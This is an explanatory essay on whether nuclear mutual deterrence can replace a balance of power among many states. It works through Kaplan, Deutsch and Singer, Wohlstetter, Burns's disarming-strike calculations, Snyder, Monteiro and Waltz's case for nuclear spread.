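# Can mutual deterrence replace a balance among many powers? Nuclear weapons and AI

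## What is a balance of power, and how does deterrence differ from it?

A balance of power exists when no state can dominate the rest because the others arm or ally against it. Writers on diplomacy use the term mostly for relations among great powers, the few states strong enough to affect everyone else's security, and usually cite Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Deterrence is a narrower idea. One state deters another when it prevents an attack by making it seem not worth the risk. Before 1945, nobody had much reason to choose between the two. Some theorists of the balance held that it needs about five great powers to last, whereas a state that can ruin any attacker with its own nuclear weapons might need no partners at all. Advanced AI reopens the question because it might give its owners a new means of retaliation or take away the existing nuclear one.

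States balance because there is no authority above them to protect them. A state that fears a stronger neighbour can build up its own strength, which theorists call internal balancing, or find allies, which they call external balancing. One such alliance was the coalition against Britain in the American War of Independence, which *Balance of Power*, an encyclopedia article, treats as an example of the balance in operation.

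If one power has 40 divisions and three others have 20 each, any of the three would lose alone, but two together match the strong power and all three outweigh it by 60 to 40. This works because allies can add their armies together and because threatened states are free to join whichever state needs help. The number of great powers, which theorists call polarity, therefore seems to matter a good deal. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar.

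### Why five?

The figure of five comes from Morton Kaplan, an American political scientist who in the 1950s tried to turn traditional diplomatic wisdom into explicit models. Kaplan (1961) later wrote in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that his balance-of-power model required "at least five essential actors", meaning major powers. In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a review of the book that introduced the model, the economist Kenneth Boulding picked out two of the rules these powers follow: stop fighting rather than eliminate a major power, and constrain any power that wants to set a principle of organisation above the separate states.

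Alliances in Kaplan's model are short and follow immediate interest, so a winner has reason to stop before destroying an enemy it may later want as an ally.

When there are only a few powers, each has little choice of allies. With three, any alliance is two against one, and if the two eliminate the third, the weaker survivor has no possible ally left. A fourth power helps, but the loss of any one brings back the three-power problem. With five, a would-be dominator faces four possible opponents, so a coalition can still form if one of them stays out because of distance, ideology or a private bargain. If one power is eliminated, the remaining four can still ally in several combinations.

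The Congress of Vienna, where the European powers negotiated a settlement after Napoleon's defeat, fits the pattern well. The victors let France remain a great power. In January 1815, while the Congress was still in session, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against their recent partners Russia and Prussia. Kaplan cited the shifting alliances at Vienna as the kind of behaviour his model predicts, though he added that it could never predict which states would be on which side.

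Kaplan acknowledged that the number was not very firm. He had argued for his equilibrium informally, and he conceded that no game-theoretic model yet existed from which it followed. Working through every strategy by computer was too complex, so he and two colleagues had designed a simplified game for human players, but they had not yet used it systematically. History was little help either. Britain rearmed in the 1930s under Stanley Baldwin, but far too little, and the theory had no criterion for deciding whether that counted as balancing. Kaplan saw the danger that someone could bend the theory to fit almost any set of facts. Boulding complained that the book never explained how the rules come to be accepted or what makes a power essential, though he remarked that eighteenth-century Poland clearly was not one of the essential powers.

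Later work does not support the figure of five. Wagner built a formal game in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* and found that systems of two to five powers can be stable, with three the most stable number in one well-defined sense. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* comes close to the opposite conclusion, that three-power systems are more warlike than two-power systems or larger ones. Its evidence is three ancient cases, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD. In such systems, the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. Having five powers was supposed to remove this danger. Three cases are limited evidence, and part of the disagreement may be about what counts as stable, since all the powers in a system can survive while fighting constantly.

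### More powers, or only two?

The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, gave the most explicit argument that having more powers makes the international system more stable. They considered a system stable only if it keeps its essential characteristics, no single state comes to dominate it, most of its members survive, and large-scale war does not occur.

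Their argument begins with a count of relationships. Each of *n* powers can deal with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of distinct pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Two powers form one pair, three form three, and five form ten, so going from two powers to five multiplies the number of pairwise relationships by ten.

In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman sets out the two reasons Deutsch and Singer gave for expecting less hostility among many powers than between two camps. One is that quarrels cut across each other. With two camps, every dispute sets the same states against the same opponents, and each side comes to see the other as simply the enemy. With many powers, an opponent on one issue is an ally on another, so implacable hatreds are less likely to form.

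The other reason is that a government's attention is limited. In a world of *n* powers, a power that divides its attention evenly among its rivals can give each a share of 1/(*n* − 1), which is all of it with two powers, half with three, and a quarter with five. Suppose, for illustration, that a slide towards war requires a state to fix at least 30 percent of its attention on one opponent. States that divide their attention evenly would reach that threshold in a world of two or three powers, but not in a world of five. Arms races, in which each side's spending feeds the other's, should also slow as the number of powers grows, for the same reason.

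One problem with the formula is that it counts possible relationships, and any two powers that could become friends could also go to war. It also assumes that each power stays free to choose its relationship with every other. If five powers form a bloc of three and a bloc of two, four of the ten pairs are allies and the other six are hostile. The cross-cutting ties are gone, even though there are still five powers. The powers' attention also becomes concentrated, because they are all watching the same front.

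In Deutsch and Singer's model, even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, because powers drop out and nothing replaces them. They pointed to Italy, where 70 or 80 city-states in 1300 had become ten by 1527. They claimed only that tight bipolar systems are a good deal worse. Their argument also leaves out the nuclear arms race. An important footnote excludes any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, and any build-up of weapons of mass destruction to very high levels.

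Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist usually associated with the case for bipolarity, drew the opposite lesson from the same facts about attention. He argued that a power that must watch four rivals watches each of them badly. Waltz (2000) later restated the point, arguing that uncertainty about the powers' relative strength multiplies as their number grows, and that states must also guess how strong coalitions are and whether they will hold together. Two powers have only one relationship to understand, and each relies mainly on its own strength, so it can misjudge an ally without disaster.

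In a world with two superpowers, each can refuse to support an ally. When its allies Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them back down. Wayman's textbook case of the multipolar danger, by contrast, is 1914. Germany felt surrounded, and it promised Austria-Hungary, its only real ally in Europe, unconditional support in the quarrel with Serbia. Russia mobilised, Germany put its war plan into effect, and most of the continent was at war.

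"Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the power or that states have divided into two hostile camps. Wayman tested the two separately, using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965. In both centuries, wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, which supports Waltz. In the twentieth century, there was more war when states were divided into two camps, which supports Deutsch and Singer, but this was apparently not the case in the nineteenth.

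These are correlations drawn from a small set of great powers, and the one major stretch of two-power dominance in the period, the Cold War, coincided with the start of the nuclear age. The data therefore cannot show whether the superpowers stayed at peace because there were two of them or because of what each could do to the other. Waltz's own account of the Cold War relied on both explanations. The first restraint he named was each superpower's ability to strike back after an attack, which depends on weapons and has no obvious connection with the number of superpowers.

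### Defence, deterrence and the force that survives

Defence means repelling an attack, or limiting the damage, once it has begun. Deterrence means discouraging a potential attacker from deciding to attack. People confuse the two because the same army can do both, but a state can be good at one and very bad at the other.

Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, an attacker may see fortifications with allied divisions behind them and conclude that an invasion would fail. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, even though the attacker may expect to win the battle. A small state with a few nuclear missiles might be unable to stop an invading army but still able to destroy the invader's capital, a loss that would outweigh the gain of any province.

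A traditional balance of power deters mostly by denial. The would-be dominator holds back because it expects the coalition to defeat it. The coalition needs enough combined strength to win, so every partner matters. Deterrence by punishment requires only that enough weapons reach their targets, though they might not.

Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on the force that would be left after the enemy's best attack. He wrote, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He therefore thought it was a mistake to judge deterrence by counting each side's bombs, because one obsolete bomber that strikes first might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. He was responding to many well-informed people in the 1950s who thought mutual deterrence could plainly replace a balance among many powers, since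 both superpowers had the bomb and general war would be suicide. They thought the only question left was how to maintain that situation at the lowest cost.

Wohlstetter took his example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would still be madness if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, while the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that if the bombers were dispersed to ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance that even one would survive an attack of that size was about one in a million. A Russian planner would therefore expect almost no bombs to land on Russian cities, rather than the ten Rovere had imagined.

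Nor is survival enough. A retaliatory force, on Wohlstetter's account, has six hurdles to clear:

1. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, year after year.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past the enemy's fighters and missile defences.
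6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A weapon that fails at any one of these hurdles fails altogether, and strength at one often brings weakness at another. Polaris, the American missile submarine then in development, would be very hard to find and destroy, but it would also be hard to reach with an order, and its small missiles could carry fewer decoys to get them through defences. Shelters alone could greatly increase the number of weapons needed. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but strong blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters perhaps to more than a thousand.

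Buying more of everything would not have solved the problem, because a squadron cost far more than the missile that could destroy it. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about sixteen million might eliminate it if it had no other protection. Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better, even allowing for missiles that fail or miss.

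An attacker always weighs the risk of striking against the risk of not striking. The Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders feared losing their satellite states, or thought an American attack was coming, a surprise strike might have seemed the smaller risk. An attack made to forestall one that seems imminent is called pre-emptive, and it is more tempting when the other side's forces are vulnerable.

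Much of this was a forecast about weapons that did not yet exist, and Wohlstetter warned that such estimates were wildly uncertain. But the distinction does not depend on his figures, and later strategists built on it. Assured retaliation, or a secure second-strike capability, is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Mutual deterrence exists when two or more rivals each have assured retaliation against the others.

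The relative size of two arsenals is a poor guide to whether deterrence will hold, so it can't be used the way a balance of power compares 40 divisions with 60. Two states with identical arsenals are in great danger if either could disarm the other by firing first. A state with a tenth of its rival's warheads may be quite safe if those warheads are at sea, its launch orders will get through and its missiles will reach their targets.

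*Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes a conflict between two bodies of theory. Traditional theorists held that a system of many powers is more stable than a system of two, while arms-control theorists generally treated each additional independent nuclear power as a direct threat to stability. Kaplan had sketched a "unit veto" system, in which any state, however weak, can destroy any other. Waltz came to think that the spread of nuclear weapons might do more good than harm, but he did not believe that they had abolished international politics. He wrote that states still live without a government above them, but that nuclear weapons "decisively change how some states provide for their own" security. Under the old system, a threatened state had a reason to want several other great powers in the world, because it might need them to balance with. It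 is less clear whether it would still need them if each power could punish any attacker alone.

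## How could assured retaliation take the place of alliances?

An ally is worth having because two armies together can do what neither could do alone. Arthur Lee Burns, who helped Kaplan design the simplified balance-of-power game, argued in *From Balance to Deterrence* (1957) that long-range nuclear missiles remove most of this advantage, so a fairly weak power can hold off a much stronger one by itself. He thought a new weapon could tilt the balance towards the nations best able to build and use it. More profoundly, it could lead the major powers to adopt new strategies, and they would then have to reconsider what their alliances and conventional forces are worth.

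### What an ally adds

Burns started from the old balance, which he modelled as an odd number of equally strong powers. Four equal powers can settle into two equal alliances with no power left outside to shift the balance, but five cannot. Burns knew that real powers are unequal, and he thought inequality generally makes it easier for a system to regain its balance, because it gives states more chances to break up a division into two camps.

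Allies in that world gain by fighting in the same place at the same time. Burns cited Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked out the mathematics of concentrated fire during the First World War. If every gun on each side can reach every gun on the other, doubling a force doubles the fire it delivers and halves the fire each of its guns receives, because the enemy has twice as many targets to shoot at. Fighting strength therefore rises with the square of numbers. A power with 40 divisions has a strength of 40², or 1,600, while an opponent with 20 has 400. If the strong power catches two such opponents separately, it faces a strength of 400 each time. If they join forces first, their 40 divisions match its strength of 1,600.

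A missile aimed at a city is no more effective when others are fired with it, at least where there are no defences to overwhelm. Distance also stops mattering once missiles can reach anywhere. Burns had pictured relations between powers as a diagram with points for total alliance, total opposition and total indifference, and he thought the point for total indifference would disappear when missiles had that reach.

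His case for deterrence without allies rests on launch sites being harder to destroy than cities. A launch site is so small and well protected that a missile fired at it will probably fail, so an attacker must use many missiles to eliminate each site. The same missile fired at a city is more likely to succeed and would destroy many times its own value. A strong power that wants to disarm a weak one therefore needs a far larger force than its victim has. If even a few of the victim's missiles survive, the attacker may lose cities worth more than anything it could hope to win. The weaker power can thus deter an attack without matching the attacker's arsenal or relying on allies.

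*Coexistence and Ideology* (1958) similarly argues that governments could no longer usefully measure the balance by the resources a state or coalition could mobilise for a long war, as they had until recently. A few hydrogen bombs could paralyse a medium-sized country, and a few dozen could cause tens of millions of casualties even in the Soviet Union or the United States.

Burns assumed that each power's aims and estimates are complete and consistent. He conceded that this is false in most cases but thought the theory could still be useful as a standard.

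### How large would a disarming strike have to be?

Let *V* be the number of launch sites the victim has, and *m* the number of missiles the attacker aims at each one. Let *h* be the chance that one of these missiles destroys its site. Each surviving site then fires one missile at a different city, and *c* is the chance that it hits. A site survives one incoming missile with probability 1 − *h*, and survives all *m* of them with probability (1 − *h*)ᵐ. The expected number of reprisal hits is therefore

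*V* × *c* × (1 − *h*)ᵐ.

Burns had used a cruder formula. If each missile had a one in a hundred chance of destroying a site, he assumed that a hundred missiles would destroy it. W. A. O'N. Waugh of Canberra University College pointed out the mistake, and Burns printed the correction in his footnotes. A hundred such missiles score one hit on average, but sometimes more than one hits, and the chance that they all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

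In the corrected example, the victim has 500 sites and the attacker aims 100 missiles at each, or 50,000 in total. About 183 sites survive. Waugh expected about 116 reprisal hits, which implies that each surviving missile has about a 0.63 chance (116/183) of hitting its city. With that figure, the formula gives the following results for larger attacks.

| Missiles aimed at each site | Missiles fired in all | Sites that survive | Expected hits on cities |
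|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 183 | 116 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 67 | 42 |
| 300 | 150,000 | 25 | 16 |
| 400 | 200,000 | 9 | 6 |
| 464 | 232,000 | 5 | 3 |

Waugh concluded that the attacker would need about 455 missiles per site to bring the expected hits down to three. The formula gives 464 if *c* is 0.63, so his figures don't quite agree, but both come to about 230,000 missiles, or some 460 for every one the victim has.

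Extra missiles bring quickly diminishing returns. The first 50,000 destroy 317 sites, the next 50,000 destroy 116, and the 50,000 after that destroy 42. Luck is also unlikely to help the attacker much. Waugh calculated that if 100 missiles were aimed at each of the 500 sites, the chance of more than 88 reprisal hits would be over 99.7 percent. Each site has about a 23 percent chance of surviving and then hitting a city, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.4 hits, and 88 is three standard deviations below the average.

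But the number of missiles needed depends heavily on *h*, the chance that each one destroys its site. If *h* were 10 percent, the attacker would need about 44 missiles per site to reduce the expected reprisal to three hits. At 50 percent it would need seven per site, and at 90 percent two. Depending on accuracy, a disarming strike could take 230,000 missiles or about 1,000.

Burns anticipated some of this. By 1957 it seemed possible that satellites could send back information about small areas anywhere in the world, and that ballistic missiles might home in on their targets late in flight. Anti-missile systems were also in prospect. He assumed that these developments would arrive together and roughly offset each other, so that missiles would remain bad at destroying other missiles and much better at destroying cities. He was guessing about the timing, and if homing came first, *h* would rise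 before any defence could bring it down again.

The number of launch sites also matters, and it explains why Burns was so much more hopeful than Wohlstetter, who was writing at almost the same time. The attacker must hit 500 targets in Burns's example but only ten in Wohlstetter's. The missiles themselves are rather similar, because Burns's corrected formula gives Wohlstetter's one-in-a-million chance that any of the ten sheltered bombers would survive if each of the ten thousand missiles has a hit chance of only about 1.6 percent.

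A small force also takes far fewer missiles to disarm. If the victim has only ten sites and *h* is one in a hundred, an attacker can reduce the expected reprisal to three hits with about 750 missiles. So in this model, a weak power can deter a strong one only if it has many launch sites, or sites that the attacker can't find.

### Why the number of powers still matters in Burns's model

Several powers together might be able to carry out a disarming strike that none could carry out alone. If two powers attack a third and share the 230,000 missiles equally, each has to supply 115,000. If nine powers attack a tenth, each supplies about 25,600. Burns concluded that the more deterring powers there are, the smaller the lead each attacker needs over the victim.

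Threatened powers would then have a reason to look for allies again. Burns expected the alliances to harden into two camps and the deterrent system to revert eventually to a balance of power. But Waugh's correction made a disarming strike so much more expensive that Burns came to think these tendencies were much weaker and slower than he had supposed. He wrote that they would begin to matter only when there were scores of deterring powers.

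Suppose every power has 500 missiles. It would then take 460 powers to have 230,000 missiles between them, which is more powers than there are countries in the world. If *h* is 10 percent, it takes 44 equal powers to disarm one more. If it is 50 percent, it takes seven, and if it is 90 percent, it takes only two, which brings back the old danger of the three-power system. The number of powers the system needs therefore depends on how well missiles can destroy other missiles.

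A coalition like this would face problems even if its members shared the expected retaliation. Three expected hits spread over nine attackers come to only a third of a hit each, but Burns pointed out that a one in ten chance of a hydrogen bomb on one's cities would deter almost as well as certainty, a consideration he set aside in the calculation. The victim could also announce that it would fire all its surviving missiles at whichever state organised the attack, so that no state would want to organise it. Each attacker would also have to fire most of its missiles while trusting its partners to do the same, and a partner that held its missiles back would then be in an excellent position to attack the others.

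Defenders can combine too. If two powers with 500 sites each promise to retaliate for one another, the attackers must target 1,000 sites. They then need about 530,000 missiles, more than twice as many as before, to limit the total retaliation to three hits. But the attackers might strike only one of the two powers. The other would then have to decide whether to fire its 500 untouched missiles and invite its own destruction. Waltz later argued, for related reasons, that allies' nuclear forces do not add up as armies do.

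Cost also limits the number of deterring powers. Burns thought the new electronic equipment would raise "the entrance fee for the deterrent Powers' club" beyond the means of most nations. But he added Japan to his list of candidates and suspected that he had underestimated how willing the United States might be to help others join. The expense makes it unlikely that there will ever be scores of deterring powers. Most states will have no deterrent of their own, so deterrence gives them no reason to stop looking for protectors.

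By the time he wrote his footnotes, Burns was more worried about the pace of invention. Planners may have many new weapon systems to choose from and know that research will soon produce others that nobody can yet describe. They can estimate how likely the enemy is to adopt each system they have thought of, but they must also allow for the chance that it has committed itself to one they haven't. If they come to think this chance is very large, they can't plan at all. Burns presumed that they would then recommend either an immediate attack or a complete understanding with the enemy, and either would end deterrence suddenly. For this to happen, it's enough that each side thinks the other might have a decisive weapon it cannot foresee, even if nobody has built one and both sides would be safer staying as they are.

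### What if everyone had a veto?

Kaplan's "unit veto" system, in which even the smallest state can destroy any other before being destroyed itself, is about the most extreme form of this substitution. Boulding noted that the first five of Kaplan's six systems form a rough progression from the balance of power, through two looser or tighter blocs, to a world with only one nation left. The unit veto falls outside this progression, and Boulding thought the prospect of hydrogen bombs in the hands of the smallest nations had inspired it. He remarked that no such system had ever existed in international relations. The closest example he could find was the Wild West, where widespread ownership of the Colt revolver, "the equalizer", apparently produced something similar between individuals.

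The revolver comparison fits poorly with the argument that such a system would be peaceful. A revolver makes a small man as dangerous as a big one, but it also rewards whoever draws first, and the winner of a gunfight may be unhurt. The veto therefore keeps the peace only if every state also has assured retaliation.

In Kaplan's later version of the system, assured retaliation comes closer to taking the place of alliances. *Morton A. Kaplan ve Uluslararası Politikada Sistem Yaklaşımı* (Arı, 1990), a Turkish study of Kaplan's models, describes a world of some twenty nuclear powers, none of which has an irresistible first strike. A successful attack can weaken an opponent considerably but cannot eliminate its forces. The system is considered generally stable because each state's nuclear capacity deters the rest. States rarely pursue hegemony because it is so hard to achieve. Wars still occur,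 but they are conventional, regional and limited. If a state uses nuclear weapons, it does so as a warning or in limited retaliation, because every state fears escalation.

Alliances are rare in this system because each state can provide for its own security, and those that exist are not ideological. Arı reports that states may still form pacts to deter a nuclear aggressor. International organisations like the United Nations have less influence than in a world of two loose blocs, because states with nuclear weapons feel strong enough to reject outside pressure.

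It's hard to know how far to trust the conclusion of general stability. Twenty powers form 190 pairs, and deterrence has to hold in all of them. The model also allows a first strike to do serious damage, so *h* in Burns's formula is not negligible. If *h* were as high as 50 percent and all the powers had equal forces, seven of them acting together could disarm an eighth power. Kaplan had warned that students of international politics can compare systems only across time, when many factors are changing at once. They can't make even that comparison for the unit veto system, whose stability is deduced from the model's assumptions.

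### Did deterrence replace the balance or join it?

In *The Balance of Power*, a history of the idea, Sheehan treats Burns as an example of a 1950s school of thought that considered the traditional balance obsolete. The school's main opponent in Sheehan's account is Glenn Snyder, an American deterrence theorist. Burns and Snyder had both contributed to *A New Balance of Power?*, a 1960 issue of the Journal of International Affairs on this question. Snyder gave a fuller answer in 1965, writing that the new military technology "has not terminated but only modified the balance of power ...".

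In Snyder's view, a second system of equilibrium formed on top of the old one after 1945. He thought its name, the balance of terror, showed that people were still preoccupied with balance. The two systems work by different principles and can be separated in theory, but in practice they are inextricably mixed.

A state with assured retaliation may still need allies in a small war. Suppose two states both have assured retaliation, and one sends troops to seize a border district of little value. The other could threaten to destroy the invader's cities, but it would lose its own in return, and probably nobody would believe it would accept that for a district. It needs troops to hold or retake the ground, and if it has too few, it needs an ally. If the invading army continues towards the capital, the stakes rise and the nuclear threat becomes more believable. The longer the defender's conventional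 forces and any allies can hold out, the later it must decide whether to carry out the threat.

A government can use Burns's arithmetic to work out how many missiles it would have left after an attack, but not what it would be willing to fire them for, so the arithmetic doesn't help with the border district. Snyder therefore leaves the central claim about national survival intact but denies that it covers everything states want from allies.

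Nearly fifty years later, Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, restated the case for substitution in a narrower form that avoids part of this objection. In *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* (2012), he distinguished balancing, which a state does, from the balance of power, which is a condition of the whole system. Traditional theory assumes that balancing leads to a balance of power. With conventional weapons this makes sense, because a state needs forces roughly equal to its rival's to deter an attack.

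Monteiro argued that nuclear weapons allow a state to balance successfully against a stronger one without making the whole system more balanced. A small arsenal that can survive an attack may deter a state with far stronger conventional and nuclear forces. The weaker state's survival is then nearly guaranteed, but global power remains as lopsided as before. Each state that does this removes one more reason for a global balance to form. Monteiro also drew on the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who had argued that nuclear weapons make alliances less important because states gain little by pooling their resources against an enemy that could destroy them all anyway.

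Monteiro thought that trying to restore an overall balance could be dangerous. If a nuclear state built up conventional forces that it could use against another nuclear state, its rival might suspect aggression and attack preventively.

Monteiro's main example was the United States after the Soviet collapse. It had far more military power than any other state, and the other major states had not built a coalition to match it. This fits the claim but does not prove it, and Monteiro gave other reasons for the same outcome. The United States had gained its position by accident when its only competitor disintegrated. He thought that if it had deliberately set out to dominate, even nuclear states would probably have balanced against it. That is quite a large concession, since those states would have had their own deterrents and, on a strict reading of the argument, no need to balance against anybody.

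Monteiro's claim holds best for the survival of nuclear states. Even if they could do without a second great power, states without nuclear weapons could still have used one. During the Cold War, a weak state that felt threatened by one superpower could often find protection from the other. Once only one superpower remained, weak states lost that option. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for fourteen of the twenty-three years after 1989, which he attributed partly to this loss of protection. His evidence also comes from a period with one dominant power, before today's three-way nuclear rivalry among the United States, Russia and China took shape.

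If nuclear weapons could replace alliances as well as Monteiro's logic suggests, many threatened states should have acquired them. He acknowledged that the theory predicts more proliferation than had occurred. By his count, only North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons since the Soviet collapse, and he attributed the low number to an indirect effect of American power. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that if that power became less dependable, the rush for nuclear weapons would come from friends of the United States who no longer trusted its guarantees and might even fear American coercion. Those states would be replacing an alliance with their own deterrent, much as Burns's model allows, provided they could afford the expense and survive the years before the weapons were ready.

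## Why did Kenneth Waltz argue that more nuclear states may be better?

Kenneth Waltz thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful, though he did not want a rush for them. Waltz (1981) made this case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a paper subtitled "More May Be Better". Seven states, counting India and Israel, had joined the nuclear club in its first 35 years, and he expected it to have ten, twelve or eighteen members someday.

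Waltz found most writing on the spread of nuclear weapons odd, because people expected new nuclear states to use the weapons on one another even though the existing ones had not. He suspected that this expectation came partly from a low opinion of third-world governments.

### Two causes of peace

By 1980 the great powers had gone 35 years without a general war, while only 21 years had separated the two world wars. Waltz credited the longer peace to two big changes. There were now two great powers instead of several, and they had nuclear weapons.

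Waltz favored bipolarity because he thought two powers relying on their own strength were less likely to misjudge each other than several powers relying on allies. The superpowers' allies counted for little. In 1978, the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of military spending in the Warsaw Pact, its alliance in Eastern Europe, and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's. West Germany, the second-largest contributor to NATO, accounted for 11.5 percent. Each superpower matched the other by building up its own strength (internal balancing), so it could withstand the loss of an ally.

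Waltz did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to create new great powers. A great power also needs economic, political and geographic strength, and no state besides the United States and the Soviet Union came close to having enough. The American economy accounted for roughly 25 percent of world output, twice the Soviet share. Britain and France had nuclear weapons but still depended on American protection. The "more" in the subtitle therefore means more nuclear states in a world that still has two great powers.

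Waltz argued that middle-sized states could no longer match a great power by allying, because "nuclear forces do not add up", a claim known as non-additivity. His technical reason was that the quality of warheads, missiles, surveillance and command systems matters more than the size of a force, so several second-rate forces combined are still second-rate. His political reason was that several European states would have to share all the work from research to deployment to reach the top level, but any one partner's decision to fire might be fatal to all of them. He thought that states would entrust such a decision only to a national government.

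The political reason is the stronger of the two. In Burns's arithmetic, missiles do add up when several attackers fire at the same launch sites. Waltz himself thought separate forces could strengthen deterrence, because the Soviet Union had to worry that a move in Europe might cause Britain or France to retaliate, which might in turn set off American forces. Allied forces can therefore make an attacker less certain of escaping punishment, even if they can't form a third superpower. Non-additivity supports the narrower conclusion that lesser states cannot tilt the balance between the two great powers by combining.

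Waltz allowed an exception for states willing to merge and lose their separate identities. Nearly twenty years later, he wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that the world would begin to treat Europe as a major force if Britain and France merged their nuclear forces to form the core of a European military organisation.

### How nuclear weapons discourage war

Waltz argued that states go to war carelessly when they expect to lose little. His example was Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 with vague plans and little information because they expected an easy victory. Between nuclear states, an attacker is in more danger the closer it gets to winning, because a state that is about to lose everything may use its nuclear weapons. The attacker can therefore safely make only small gains, which are hardly worth a war.

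A little algebra shows how strong this effect could be. Let *G* be the value of what the attacker hopes to win, *L* its loss if the victim retaliates, and *r* the chance of retaliation. For an attacker that simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, attacking pays only if

(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*, which means *r* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the attacker can accept any chance of retaliation below 50 percent. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent. Waltz made the same point without numbers when he argued that an attacker needs probable success in a conventional war but assured success in a nuclear one. This also answers an old worry about deterrence, that a state whose cities are still standing would have no good reason to retaliate once its threat had failed. The state might not retaliate, but the attacker would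 have to be almost certain of that before striking.

Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons make the results of war easier to predict. In 1914 both Germany and France hoped for victory, although they believed their forces were quite evenly matched. In 1941 Japan counted on a chain of unlikely events, including a German defeat of the Soviet Union and an American loss of will. The outcome of such wars depends on morale, allies and luck, and a small error in the estimate can turn an expected victory into a defeat. If a planner expects to lose two cities in a nuclear war and would in fact lose ten, the right decision is still to avoid the war, despite the enormous error.

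Bipolarity is supposed to help keep the peace by making relative strength easier to estimate. Nuclear weapons are supposed to make that estimate matter less, so the more they do this, the less bipolarity contributes to peace.

States also go to war to make their borders safer. Before the First World War, Germany planned to defeat France quickly so that it would not have to fight France and Russia at once. A state that relies on deterrence by punishment needs less territory, because its missiles protect it just as well without extra land to fall back on. This removes the security motive for conquest but not other motives, such as France's desire to regain Alsace-Lorraine for its own sake.

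Finally, a defender usually cares more about keeping its land than an attacker cares about taking it, so the defender's threat to run terrible risks is easier to believe. Waltz thought weak states' threats would be especially believable, since these states could lose so much so fast in a conventional war. But this argument applies only when ownership of the land is clear. He did not think Israel's nuclear weapons could protect the territories it had occupied, because nobody would expect Israel to commit national suicide for them.

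The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a later version of the argument, objects that wars often have no obvious attacker. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland. If both had had nuclear weapons, each might have stood firm, believing that the other would be too frightened to fight. Waltz's advice would then be dangerous for a state that thought its enemy knew it too. Waltz replied, in effect, that nuclear states grope towards agreement about whose interests are vital. He pointed to the long border between East and West in Europe, where there had not even been skirmishes. But that border had been fixed for decades, and the hard cases are disputes in which both sides think they are defending something.

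Waltz also expected that, if deterrence failed, a few well-chosen nuclear strikes would sober everyone up and end the fighting quickly. He based this on what frightened leaders ought to do. The review contrasts that expectation with President Eisenhower's private view that the United States, once in a nuclear exchange, would have to keep going until the enemy was destroyed.

### What a small force needs

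A poor state can deter a rich one without keeping up with its technology, because an old missile only has to survive an attack and reach a city. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with its longer range and greater firepower, made older battleships obsolete. A better missile does not make older missiles obsolete, because missiles are not built to fight each other. Waltz took this point from Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, who wrote that "weapons that do not have to fight their like do not become useless" when newer types appear.

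Waltz thought technical superiority would matter again in one case, if a breakthrough in missile defence let one side shoot down whatever survived its first strike. He mentioned this possibility only briefly in 1981 and later dismissed it. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes him from the debate with Scott Sagan: "The best thing about such defenses is that they won't work." He thought that even starting to build them would lead other states to enlarge their arsenals or acquire new ones. His view that defences won't work is a judgement about engineering, and nothing else in his theory guarantees that it will stay true.

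A deterrent force must meet three requirements:

1. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
2. Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
3. Its weapons must not go off by accident or without authorisation.

Waltz thought small forces could meet the first requirement because nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, which makes them easy to hide and move. People feared that terrorists could hide a bomb, and he saw no reason states would be worse at it. A small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others infer that it had more. An attacker would have to be certain how many weapons there were, where they were, and that none would be moved or fired before its strike arrived.

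Suppose the attacker can hit only ten of the twenty targets and can't tell the ten real weapons from the ten dummies. On average it destroys five real weapons, and its chance of destroying all ten is one in 184,756. If it can hit all twenty targets, it destroys every real weapon, and the dummies only make it use more missiles.

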